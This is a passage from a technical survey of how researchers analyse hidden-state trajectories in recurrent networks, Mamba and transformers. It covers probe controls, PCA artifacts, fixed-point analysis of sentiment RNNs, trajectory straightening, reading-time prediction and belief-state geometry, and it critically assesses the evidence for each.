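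*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. *Love* can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which may make it a poor comparison for a task that depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the hidden states. This accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort it needs. Unlike selectivity, this measure does not require researchers to tune the probe first.

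Probes at successive steps need controls for position as well as word identity, because a probe can predict a property that is more common early in a sequence just from how far along a state is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with this problem in transformers. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning leads to the right answer when researchers transplant it. States from early positions do so more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can only use position to predict it. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, so they could tell successful from unsuccessful states at the same position.

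*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, though the network may not use the property.

### Does the code change, or only the content?

A probe trained at one step can also fail at another even when the information is present, because the network encodes it differently there. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is one way to look for such changes. It finds the weighted sums of units that correlate most strongly between the states at two steps. If the network only rotated its states at every step, cosines between states at different steps would change, but CCA would still find a perfect match. Morcos and colleagues confirmed this with a simple artificial network.

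Their finding that hidden states vary a great deal over a sequence comes from comparing LSTM states at each of 20 steps with those at the last step. CCA showed little similarity except in the few steps just before the last. However, the network reads a new word at every step, so the states also differ in content. Two states 15 words apart might have little in common even if the network encoded everything the same way throughout.

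To separate the two causes, Morcos and colleagues fed the network the same input 20 times in a row. The states were highly similar under CCA when the repetition began early in the text, but much less similar when it began after many different words. How the state changes therefore depends on the earlier input. Giulianelli and colleagues' method is better suited to testing whether a code changes, because the subject's number stays the same from the noun to the verb. If a probe fails at a later step, the reason can't be that the correct answer has changed.

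### Smooth curves from random walks

A trajectory plotted with PCA often forms a smooth arc or loop, which is easy to mistake for an orderly computation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. They proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, most of the variance lies in the first few components. Along component *k*, the walk's position after *t* of *T* steps follows a wave:

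$$\text{position}_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \qquad \text{share of variance} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Since cos 2θ equals 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, even though the walk has no structure. A high share of variance in two components is therefore not evidence that a network computes in two dimensions.

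Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied this to a network's weights during training, but the mathematics is the same for hidden states over a long text. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn described a related effect in neuroscience data: PCA produces oscillations from any noise that is smooth over time. Hidden states are often smooth over time because each one is computed partly from the one before.

One way to test such a pattern is to find the components with one text and plot another text along them. Two random walks in many dimensions have almost no steps in common, so a parabola produced by a random walk would disappear, but a pattern that the network produces regularly should return. It is also safer to compare two sentences at the same step, as Elman did with *boy* and *boys*, than to interpret the shape of one curve. The two states will differ right after the subject because the network has read different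 words, so a test for agreement has to check whether they still differ in the same direction just before the verb.

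## Recurrent networks analysed as dynamical systems

A plotted trajectory shows which states a network passed through while reading one text, but not which states it would pass through with another. Finding that out requires studying the update rule *F*, which computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current word. *F* is nonlinear and acts on hundreds of numbers at once, so it is very hard to understand as a whole. Near certain states, however, a linear formula approximates it well, and linear formulas are easy to analyse.

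### Finding states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for states that the network leaves almost unchanged. One holds the input *x* fixed and defines

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h, x) - h\|^2$$

which is half the squared distance that the state *h* moves in one step. A program starts from states that the network visited while doing its task and adjusts them to make *q* smaller. If *q* reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. If *q* is merely very small, the state is a slow point, which is often just as useful, because a network that reads 200 words doesn't need a memory that lasts forever.

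A network with a single unit that follows the rule *F*(*h*) = tanh(2*h*) when there is no input has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. (The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.) At 0 the slope of *F* is 2, so each step doubles a small displacement and the state moves away. At 0.96 the slope is 0.17, so each step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth. The unit ends up at 0.96 from any positive start and at −0.96 from any negative one, so it can store one yes-or-no answer. Running the network would show only the two stable points. Minimising *q* also finds the unstable point at 0, which separates the starting states that lead to 0.96 from those that lead to −0.96.

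Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three yes-or-no values and to change each one when it received a pulse. Of the 26 fixed points they found, eight were stable, one for each combination of the three values. Another 16 were saddles, unstable in one direction and stable in all others. To check whether the network uses a saddle to switch between memories, they strengthened a pulse in small steps. The trajectories came closer to the saddle until the network switched to the other memory.

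### From slopes to memory

In a network with many units, the slope becomes a table *J*, which contains the effect of a small change in each unit on the next value of every unit. A second table, *K*, does the same for the input. Near a fixed point *h*\* at zero input,

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + K x_t$$

*J* has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a displacement. The factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue λ. A displacement of size 1 along such a direction has size λ after one token and λ*ᵏ* after *k* tokens. To express this as a duration, one sets it equal to an exponential decay with time constant τ:

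$$|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

After τ tokens, 37% of the displacement remains. Small differences between eigenvalues close to 1 matter a great deal:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in tokens | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | practically nothing |
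| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 84% |

The formula uses the magnitude |λ| because some eigenvalues are complex. With a complex eigenvalue, the displacement also rotates as it shrinks. If |λ| is greater than 1, the displacement grows, as along the unstable direction of a saddle.

### A line that accumulates evidence

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, two simpler gated networks (one of them the GRU) and plain recurrent networks without gates. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from other film reviews.

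With the input set to zero, they found about 500 slow points for each architecture, where a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. The points lie along a curve that forms an approximate line attractor, meaning that the state soon returns to the line if it is off it and otherwise stays roughly where it is. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest direction has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two of about 100, while the average review has about 175 words. The slowest direction runs along the line, which points the same way as the weights that turn the state into a prediction.

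Positive words push the state towards one end of the line, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. If *v* is the part of a word's push that enters the slowest direction, the position *s* on the line follows

$$s_t \approx \lambda s_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$

Suppose that λ is 0.999 along the line and 0.5 in another direction, which responds to nouns. With invented pushes, the review *Delicious food but slow service* gives the following positions:

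| Word | Push along the line | Position on the line | Push in the fast direction | Position in the fast direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *delicious* | +1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| *food* | 0 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.00 |
| *but* | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| *slow* | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| *service* | 0 | 0.60 | +1 | 1.13 |

The review ends at 0.60, on the positive side. After ten neutral words, the position on the line would be 0.59, while the position in the fast direction would have fallen to 0.001. One can also calculate the effect of a new word. If *horrible* has a push of −1.5, adding it to the review would move the state to −0.90 and make the prediction negative.

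The line of slow points is better evidence than a smooth curve in a PCA plot, because the points and their eigenvalues are computed from the update rule rather than from a recorded trajectory. The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of network and data set, though one of the plain networks also had an unstable oscillation.

The linear approximation works well for one step but not for a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state from the nearest slow point, with an error of around 10% of the state's length. A state may move much less than its own length in one step, so judging this figure also requires the error from predicting no movement. Over many steps the errors added up, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear network trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem is the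 approximation rather than the task. Switching between many approximations can help. Sussillo and Barak replaced a 100-unit network, which had to average the last two inputs, with linear formulas for 2,000 slow points, always using the formula for the closest point. This reproduced quite well how the network stored the newer input (mean squared error 0.0067), but the error for the older input was 0.074.

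A network that moves along such a line is in effect counting positive and negative words. This is reasonable because a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order, does better or almost as well. It reached 88.5% on IMDB, more than any of the four networks, but 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the GRU, so the GRU must be doing something besides counting.

### How *not* changes the words after it

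Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, tested whether a GRU uses the word order that a bag-of-words model ignores. When they shuffled the words of the test reviews, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to around the level of the bag-of-words model. The network therefore uses word order, which it needs to distinguish *bad* from *not bad*.

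They fed the network each of the 10,000 most common words, starting from a state on the line, and measured how much each word changed the table *K*, meaning how differently the network would process the next word. *Not*, *never*, *very* and *definitely* caused large changes, but so did *two* and *poisoning*, so the method also selects words that we wouldn't call modifiers.

These words push the state off the line, where the next word has a different effect. If *d* is the distance from the line in a given direction, the effect of a word is roughly

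$$v(x) + d \cdot m(x)$$

where *m* is how much the word's effect changes per unit of distance. With three such directions instead of one, the formula accounts for 98% of the variation in *K*. The distance then shrinks as the state returns to the line. In the two main directions, the average time constants are 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

For example, suppose *delicious* has *v* = 1 and *m* = −2, and *not* pushes the state to *d* = 1 in the slower direction. With a time constant of 4.3, *d* is multiplied by 0.79 at each token. The effect of *delicious* is 1 − 2 = −1 directly after *not*, −0.26 with two words in between (*not at all delicious*), and 0.80, nearly the normal value, with ten. *Extremely* pushes the state to the opposite side of the line. If *d* is −0.5, *delicious* has twice its normal effect.

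Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested this by removing, at every step, the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the two main directions. *Not* and *extremely* then lost their effect, and accuracy fell significantly, while removing a random plane made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the network uses these directions. A plot of the first two principal components would have missed them, because the states vary much more along the line.

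The same plane explains why the network, unexpectedly, gives extra weight to the beginning of a review. The network's starting state is far from the line, in the region where words count more. Correcting this by removing the plane from the starting state made the network get 68 more test reviews wrong (0.17%), which is a small change, but removing a random plane had no effect.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether they had found everything that matters by adding modifiers whose effects decay, and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review, to the bag-of-words model. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. The added parts also make the model more flexible, which may account for some of the gain. On IMDB the extended model outperformed the GRU, with 90.75% against 89.63%. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the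 two work in the same way, and the intervention is better evidence on that question.

### More than two classes

A network that sorts text into three topics, such as world news, sports and business, needs more than a single line. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that the network keeps only two numbers rather than three totals. The slow points form a triangle, and words such as *football* push the state towards the corner for their topic.

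Two numbers are enough because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores, and only two of those differences are independent. The network calculates the probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 2. In general, *N* exclusive classes need *N* − 1 dimensions. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this for up to 10 classes in an artificial language, where *N* − 1 dimensions contained more than 95% of the variance in the hidden states.

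The relations between the classes also matter:

| Task | Labels | Shape formed by the slow points | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 3, exclusive | Triangle | 2 |
| News topics | 4, exclusive | Tetrahedron | 3 |
| Yelp stars | 5, ordered | Part of a plane | 2 |
| Emotions in comments | 2, independent | Square | 2 |
| Artificial language | 3, independent | Cube | 3 |

A text can express several emotions at once, so each emotion needs its own total. For star ratings, the network tracks the intensity of the language as well as its position on a line from bad to good. *Horrible* therefore has a different effect from several uses of *poor*, and *okay* counts as evidence for three stars.

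Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from the training data by counting how often each word occurs in each class and applying latent semantic analysis to the resulting table. For the star ratings, the two strongest patterns accounted for more than 95% of the variation. Much of the geometry therefore comes from the statistics of the text, as with regular offsets between word vectors. It also depends on training, since a strong penalty on large weights can reduce the number of dimensions. For the emotions, the match with the artificial language appeared only after they balanced the number of examples per class.

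*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes text classification with recurrent networks in these terms. But a network can do all of these tasks by adding up evidence and forgetting the rest. Aitken and colleagues point out that pure addition can't solve language modelling or translation. To handle subject-verb agreement, for example, a network also has to stop using the subject's number after the verb. The GRUs that Aitken and colleagues used for natural text had only 256 units, and Sussillo and Barak had already warned that their own tasks were deliberately simple.

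A further limitation is that the fixed points found can depend on the choice of reference input. Fixed points at zero input show what the network would do if nothing informative arrived, but a network reading a text receives a new word at every step. In the sentiment networks, using the average word vector instead of zero gave the same results. However, another of Sussillo and Barak's networks produced waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. Its relevant fixed points existed only with that input, so a search at zero input would have missed them.

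### Memory in Mamba

Mamba belongs to a family of modern recurrent networks called state-space models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that their eigenvalues are parameters of the architecture, so there is no need to search for slow points first. In the notation of Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, one channel of a layer multiplies its old state at each token by

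$$\lambda_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}$$

and then adds the new input. The number *a* is fixed after training, but the step size Δ depends on the current token. If *a* is 1, a token with Δ = 0.01 preserves 99% of the state and one with Δ = 0.7 only half. Because Δ also scales the new input, a large step both erases old information and writes new information.

The update is linear in the state, so a layer can be analysed without approximation once the step sizes are known. But *Mamba Modulation* (2025) notes that the update matrix is different at every token, so a channel has no single time constant. Its decay over a particular text is the product of the factors for each token, exp(−*a*ΣΔ). The step sizes in higher layers also depend on the output of lower ones, so the model as a whole isn't linear. It is also much larger than the networks in the earlier studies. By the dimensions in *GHOST* (2026),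 the state of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has 524,288 numbers in each of its 48 layers, about 25 million in total.

The eigenvalues also limit what such models can do. According to *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026), they must average slightly below 1 to keep the state stable, so old information fades. With an average factor of 0.999, only 0.005% of a state is left after 10,000 tokens. Another limit concerns parity, the task of determining whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A simple solution is to multiply the state by −1 each time a one appears, but Mamba's factors are powers of *e*, so they are always positive and cannot reverse the state's sign. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and co-workers that linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity at finite precision.

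Memory varies between layers in Mamba. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) finds from the eigenvalues that layers 16 and 17 tend to keep information for a long time. The step sizes in these layers also helped predict how long people take to read each word. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) also finds an unusually large number of long-memory channels in layer 17. This agreement is encouraging, but layer numbers are comparable only between models of the same depth.

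A slow decay shows that a channel could hold information for a long time, but it doesn't show which information the channel holds. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states of a frozen Mamba model, then compares the reconstruction with the original to see which kinds of information the model loses. The decoder is a kind of probe and has the same weakness as other probes, since it may guess a lost word from the words around it.

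*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) uses interventions to study the "state sink", a tendency of Mamba models to take unusually large steps at boundary tokens, such as line breaks. In Mamba-1, the channels a probe had selected carried the causal effect. In Mamba-2, where the study worked with heads (groups of channels), heads other than those the probe ranked most active could also account for the effect.

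## Token-by-token trajectories in transformers

In a recurrent network, the update rule *F* computes the next state from only the current state and the next word. In a transformer, every position can also use information from all earlier positions through attention, so the newest hidden state is only a small part of what determines the text that follows. Researchers can still record the hidden states at successive tokens and connect them into a trajectory, but its shape is harder to interpret.

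### What the newest hidden state leaves out

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, treat a language model as a dynamical system whose state is the whole context window of *L* tokens:

$$H_{t+1} = F(H_t), \qquad H_t = (h_{t-L+1}, \ldots, h_t)$$

Their main model is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. Each hidden state has 1,536 numbers and the window holds 3,096 tokens, so *H* has about 4.8 million numbers in each layer, of which the newest token contributes 1,536.

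At each position, the computation starts from the input vector of the current token, not from the previous position's state, and attention in each layer adds information from the layer below. No later position uses the top layer's state directly, so that state affects the rest of the text only through the token that the program chooses from it.

Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to the input vectors of a prompt and compared the answers, always letting the model choose the most probable token. In about 90% of pairs, both runs first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their newest states could even shrink. Once their tokens differed, the runs quickly moved apart. To find out whether attention carries the difference forward, they limited it to the last *w* tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. They diverged almost at once with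 very small windows, not at all with medium-sized ones, and after a delay with large ones. Jaca and colleagues attribute the stability with medium-sized windows to the altered prompt dropping out of the window before it could change a token.

They interpret the divergence as a sign of chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. But most of the growth happened in a single jump, and exponential curves generally fitted the growth badly. Two runs that have produced different words will have different hidden states in any language model, so the jump is weak evidence of chaos. The window experiment better supports the more modest claim that the model's state is spread over many positions, because it is an intervention.

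In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) reached a similar conclusion without an intervention. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions and used CKA to compare its hidden states with an image model's vectors for the actual pictures. The average over 128 generated tokens matched the image vectors better than the state at any single token did. Averaging over the prompt's tokens brought no such gain, but this comparison is not quite fair because the hidden states at the first tokens of a prompt can't contain information about a caption that comes later.

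Jaca and colleagues call a trajectory across tokens within one layer "horizontal" and a trajectory across layers at one token "vertical". Neither repeats a fixed update of a single vector, because a horizontal step depends on the whole window and each vertical step uses a different layer's weights. The search for fixed points of *F* therefore doesn't apply directly, and most studies describe the geometry of the recorded states instead.

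### Step size, angle and extrapolation error

Three measures are common. The step from one token to the next is the vector

$$v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$$

and its length is the step size. The angle between two successive steps, often called curvature, is 0° if the trajectory continues straight ahead and 180° if it goes back the way it came. Extrapolation error uses several earlier states. A program fits a straight line to, say, the last three states, extends it by one token and measures how far the actual state is from that point.

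Suppose the last three states were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), so that the line leads to (3, 0):

| Next state | Step size | Angle | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | 0° | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 90° | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 180° | 2 |

Judging a measured angle requires knowing the angle that would occur without any tendency to move in a particular direction. For a random walk, this angle is 90°, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles.

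If the states are independent points, with no connection between one token and the next, the angle is larger. Take three such points *x*, *y* and *z*, centred on their mean. In many dimensions they all have about the same length *r* and are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of the two steps is

$$(z - y)\cdot(y - x) = z\cdot y - z\cdot x - y\cdot y + y\cdot x \approx -r^2$$

Each step has length √2·*r*, so the cosine is −*r*²/(2*r*²), or −0.5, and the angle is 120°. The two steps point partly in opposite directions because the first ends at *y* and the second starts there. A vector shared by all the states makes ordinary cosines misleading, but it doesn't affect this result because it cancels in every step.

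Real hidden states lie somewhere between these two cases, since neighbouring words share some context. Suppose that centred states have a cosine of ρ with the next state and ρ² with the one after that, as they would if each state kept a fading trace of the last. The cosine between successive steps is then

$$\frac{2\rho - \rho^2 - 1}{2(1-\rho)} = -\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

The angle is about 104° when ρ = 0.5 and approaches 90° as ρ approaches 1. So it can fall well below 120° just because the states change more slowly, even if they never continue in the same direction.

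In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured the cosine between successive steps in the final layer of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reasoned about law, science, code and mathematics. The mean was about −0.4 in every case. Anderson calls this a universal "oscillatory signature" and suggests that attention and feedforward layers push in opposite directions. But independent states would give −0.5, and a fading trace with ρ = 0.2 gives exactly −0.4. The result mainly shows that neighbouring states in the final layer have little in common, which isn't surprising in a layer that has to predict a different word each time.

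### Do trajectories become straighter?

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took their hypothesis from vision research. A network that has to predict what comes next would benefit from arranging its states along straight lines, because it could then find the next state by continuing the line. They measured the angles in 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words, in five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

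The average angle fell from the first layer to the middle ones in every model, and it fell further in larger models. It rose again in the later layers for some sentences. An untrained network of the same design showed no such change, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained a small model on different amounts of text. With 1 million words, the angle hardly changed between layers. It fell more with 10 million words and more again with 100 million, but a billion words didn't reduce it further. More training text normally improves prediction, so the last result is evidence against a simple link between straightness and good predictions.

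In another experiment, they gave the model the first three tokens of a sentence and had it generate seven more, always choosing the most probable token. The trajectories of these sentences were straighter than those of the real continuations. Straighter sentences also tended to have words that were less surprising, as measured by how often three-word sequences occur in text. Both comparisons use sentences with different words. A model that always picks the most probable token tends to produce common words and familiar phrases, which might lead to smaller angles for reasons unrelated to extrapolation.

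Hosseini and Fedorenko report how much the angle between successive steps changed from the first layer, and their graphs show average drops of less than 15°. The first layer's states still mostly reflect individual words, so the angle there is probably close to 120°. If so, it stays above 90° in the middle layers, and each step on average goes slightly backwards relative to the one before. For steps of equal length, extending the last step predicts the next state better than assuming no movement only if the angle is below 60°. A drop from 120° to 105° would therefore be evidence that trained networks carry more context from word to word, but not that they predict by following straight lines.

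Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested the effect in a larger model, Gemma 2 27B. As a control, they shuffled the tokens of 600 passages, which keeps the same tokens and range of positions but destroys the sentences. Straightening was much weaker in the shuffled text, so token identity and position cannot explain all of it. But shuffling also separates words that belong together, such as the words of a phrase, which would make the states change faster and increase the angle even if the model never extrapolated.

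They also measured how straightening develops as a model learns from its context. They placed 36 common words on a 6-by-6 grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words, up to 1,024 tokens long. With more context, the model gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and new five-word walks became straighter in the middle layers. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the neighbours' scores. A correlation over five averages is weak evidence that the two are linked, because any two quantities that rise with context length will correlate. Comparing different walks at the same position would show whether straighter walks lead to better predictions.

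The link did not hold when the model answered questions after seeing eight examples. Its trajectories became straighter at the repeated parts of the template but not elsewhere, and changes in straightness were unrelated to whether the model could solve the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model has several strategies, only some of which produce straight trajectories. This explanation is reasonable, but the results also fit the view that straightness reflects how regular the text is and has little to do with how the model makes predictions. Neither study changed the shape of a trajectory inside a model to test whether the model's predictions get worse.

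*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measured where in a text the straightening occurs by aligning hidden states from stories at the ends of sentences. Straightening was strongest at a sentence's last word, while step size and surprise were greatest immediately afterwards. The last word normally comes with punctuation, so particular tokens could contribute to this pattern.

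Straightening also seems to occur in people. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, used brain scans of people listening to speech and found that trajectories became straighter from lower auditory areas to higher ones. Their method relies on a link between a trajectory's curvature and how slowly individual responses change, so a straighter trajectory in the brain may also reflect longer memory.

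### Predicting how long people take to read a word

People read improbable words more slowly. The standard measure of improbability is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. Researchers now usually get this probability from a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, asked whether the model's hidden states can predict differences in reading time that surprisal doesn't. The hypothesis is that readers have a sense of where a sentence is heading and slow down when a word forces them to revise it.

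Barenholtz fitted a line to GPT-2's layer-6 hidden states for the three preceding words and calculated the extrapolation error for the next word. The main data are 845,479 reading times from 181 people, who read ten stories one word at a time. The statistical model also included the word's length, frequency, position and surprisal, and the reading time for the previous word.

Extrapolation error had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.044), and it predicted reading times independently. To compare the two effects, Barenholtz divided the words into thirds on each measure:

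| Group of words | Increase in log reading time | Slower by about |
|---|---|---|
| Low surprisal, low error | 0 (baseline) | 0 |
| Low surprisal, high error | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| High surprisal, low error | 0.039 | 4.0% |
| High surprisal, high error | 0.047 | 4.8% |

The effect of extrapolation error is about a fifth as large as that of surprisal. Adding extrapolation error improved AIC, a measure of fit that deducts two points for each added predictor, by only 2.5 for GPT-2, but by 67 for the similarly sized Pythia-160M and by 13.3 for Pythia-410M.

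Barenholtz also tested garden-path sentences such as *The horse raced past the barn fell*, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation. More than 2,000 people had read 24 such items. Surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 didn't improve the predictions, while extrapolation error improved the AIC by 10.7. However, the result depends on the settings. Within the same layer, a five-word line didn't improve the AIC and a seven-word line improved it by 31.4, although Barenholtz reports that three words consistently worked best. The effect also weakened when the analysis allowed for some items being harder than others. With only 24 items, one can't tell whether readers slowed down because of the changes in direction or because of other properties of these sentences.

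A further control tested whether large steps of any kind slow readers down. In GPT-2, larger steps went with faster reading, while larger extrapolation errors went with slower reading. In the Pythia models, both went with slower reading, so the GPT-2 result for step size did not replicate.

The independent-points calculation also casts doubt on whether GPT-2's states have a direction that a word could break. Barenholtz took the cosine between the fitted line and the next step, ignoring its sign, and compared it with 0.029, the value for two random vectors. But the line and the next step share a state, namely the one for the previous word. Through three independent points, the line runs in the direction from the first to the third, so its cosine with the next step is about −0.5. The same kind of calculation for five points gives −0.45. Without the sign, the expected values are close to those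 measured in layer 6:

| | Three-word line, next step | Three-word line, one step later | Five-word line, next step | Five-word line, one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Independent points | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The measured values therefore show no sign of momentum, although the small values one step later suggest a weak connection over more than one word. Barenholtz accepts that direction in this layer disappears after one word and attributes the effect to continuity over a few words.

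That leaves open what the extrapolation error measures. For a three-word line, the predicted state is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}h_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}h_{t-2} - \tfrac{2}{3}h_{t-3}$$

If the states are close to independent, an unusual state for the previous word increases the extrapolation error more than an unusual state for the current word. People often slow down one word after a difficult one, so the measure could partly reflect the previous word's difficulty. The analysis includes the previous reading time but not that word's frequency or surprisal. Token identity may also matter, because the low-surprisal words with high errors include many connecting words, such as *and*, *as* and *that*. The listed controls include neither word class nor sentence boundaries. The study is correlational, and Barenholtz suggests testing the effect with sentences that match in surprisal but differ in extrapolation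 error.

### Hidden states as beliefs about a hidden process

In all of these studies, researchers looked for a simple shape in the trajectory. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead calculated in advance where the hidden states should lie. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes with known rules, and used those rules to work out what an ideal observer would know after each token.

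One of their examples produces sequences of the form 0, 1, random, 0, 1, random, where the random token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The process has three states: S₀ always produces 0, S₁ always produces 1, and S_R produces the random token. An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state the process is in. The observer's belief is a probability for each state, and every token changes it by Bayes' rule:

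$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the old belief, and the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability that each state produces the token *x* and then moves to each other state. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 0. If the process was in S₀, it certainly produced 0 and is now in S₁, which contributes 1/3. It can't have been in S₁. If it was in S_R, it produced 0 with probability 1/2 and is now in S₀, which contributes 1/6. The total is 1/2, so after division the belief is 1/3 for S₀, 2/3 for S₁ and 0 for S_R. The next token settles the matter:

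| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first and last rows predict the next token equally well but contain different information. After 0, 1 the observer knows that the token after next will be 0, which the observer can't know at the start. A network that tracks beliefs should represent these two cases differently, even though training only rewards it for predicting the next token.

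Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For a more complicated process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the belief from the transformer's 64-dimensional hidden states in the last layer, and the same fractal appeared. The regression's error fell as the transformer was trained, so the pattern doesn't come from the architecture. When they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, the pattern also held for the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from arbitrary vectors.

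In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities have nearly the same geometry, so the result could simply reflect the network's output. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which many of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction. Distances between an ideal observer's beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the beliefs read from the network, while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The beliefs could be read from all layers together but not from the last layer alone. This fits the theory, because the last layer only has to represent what matters for the next token.

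This is better evidence than a curve found in a plot, because the theory specified the shape beforehand and the second process separated that shape from the output. But the evidence still comes from a probe, and Shai and colleagues did not change a belief inside the network and check whether its later predictions changed accordingly. The processes also have only a few hidden states and tokens. Nobody knows the process behind ordinary text, so one can't calculate the ideal beliefs for a large language model.

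The example also shows that the angle between steps reveals little about a computation. Once the observer of the repeating sequence knows the current state, the belief moves from corner to corner of the triangle and turns by 120° every time. Independent points give the same angle, although here each belief follows exactly from the one before.

### Directions that shift during a conversation

Researchers who use probes usually assume that a direction in the hidden states means the same thing everywhere in a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) questions a similar assumption in sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state down into a small number of features. Sparse autoencoders treat the concepts at different positions as independent, but in real text the hidden states depend on their context and their statistics change as the text goes on.

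The assumption can also fail for a single property. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identified directions in language models that correlate with features such as factuality. A statement on the factual side at the start of a conversation could be on the non-factual side by the end, or the reverse. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts mostly stayed on the same side.

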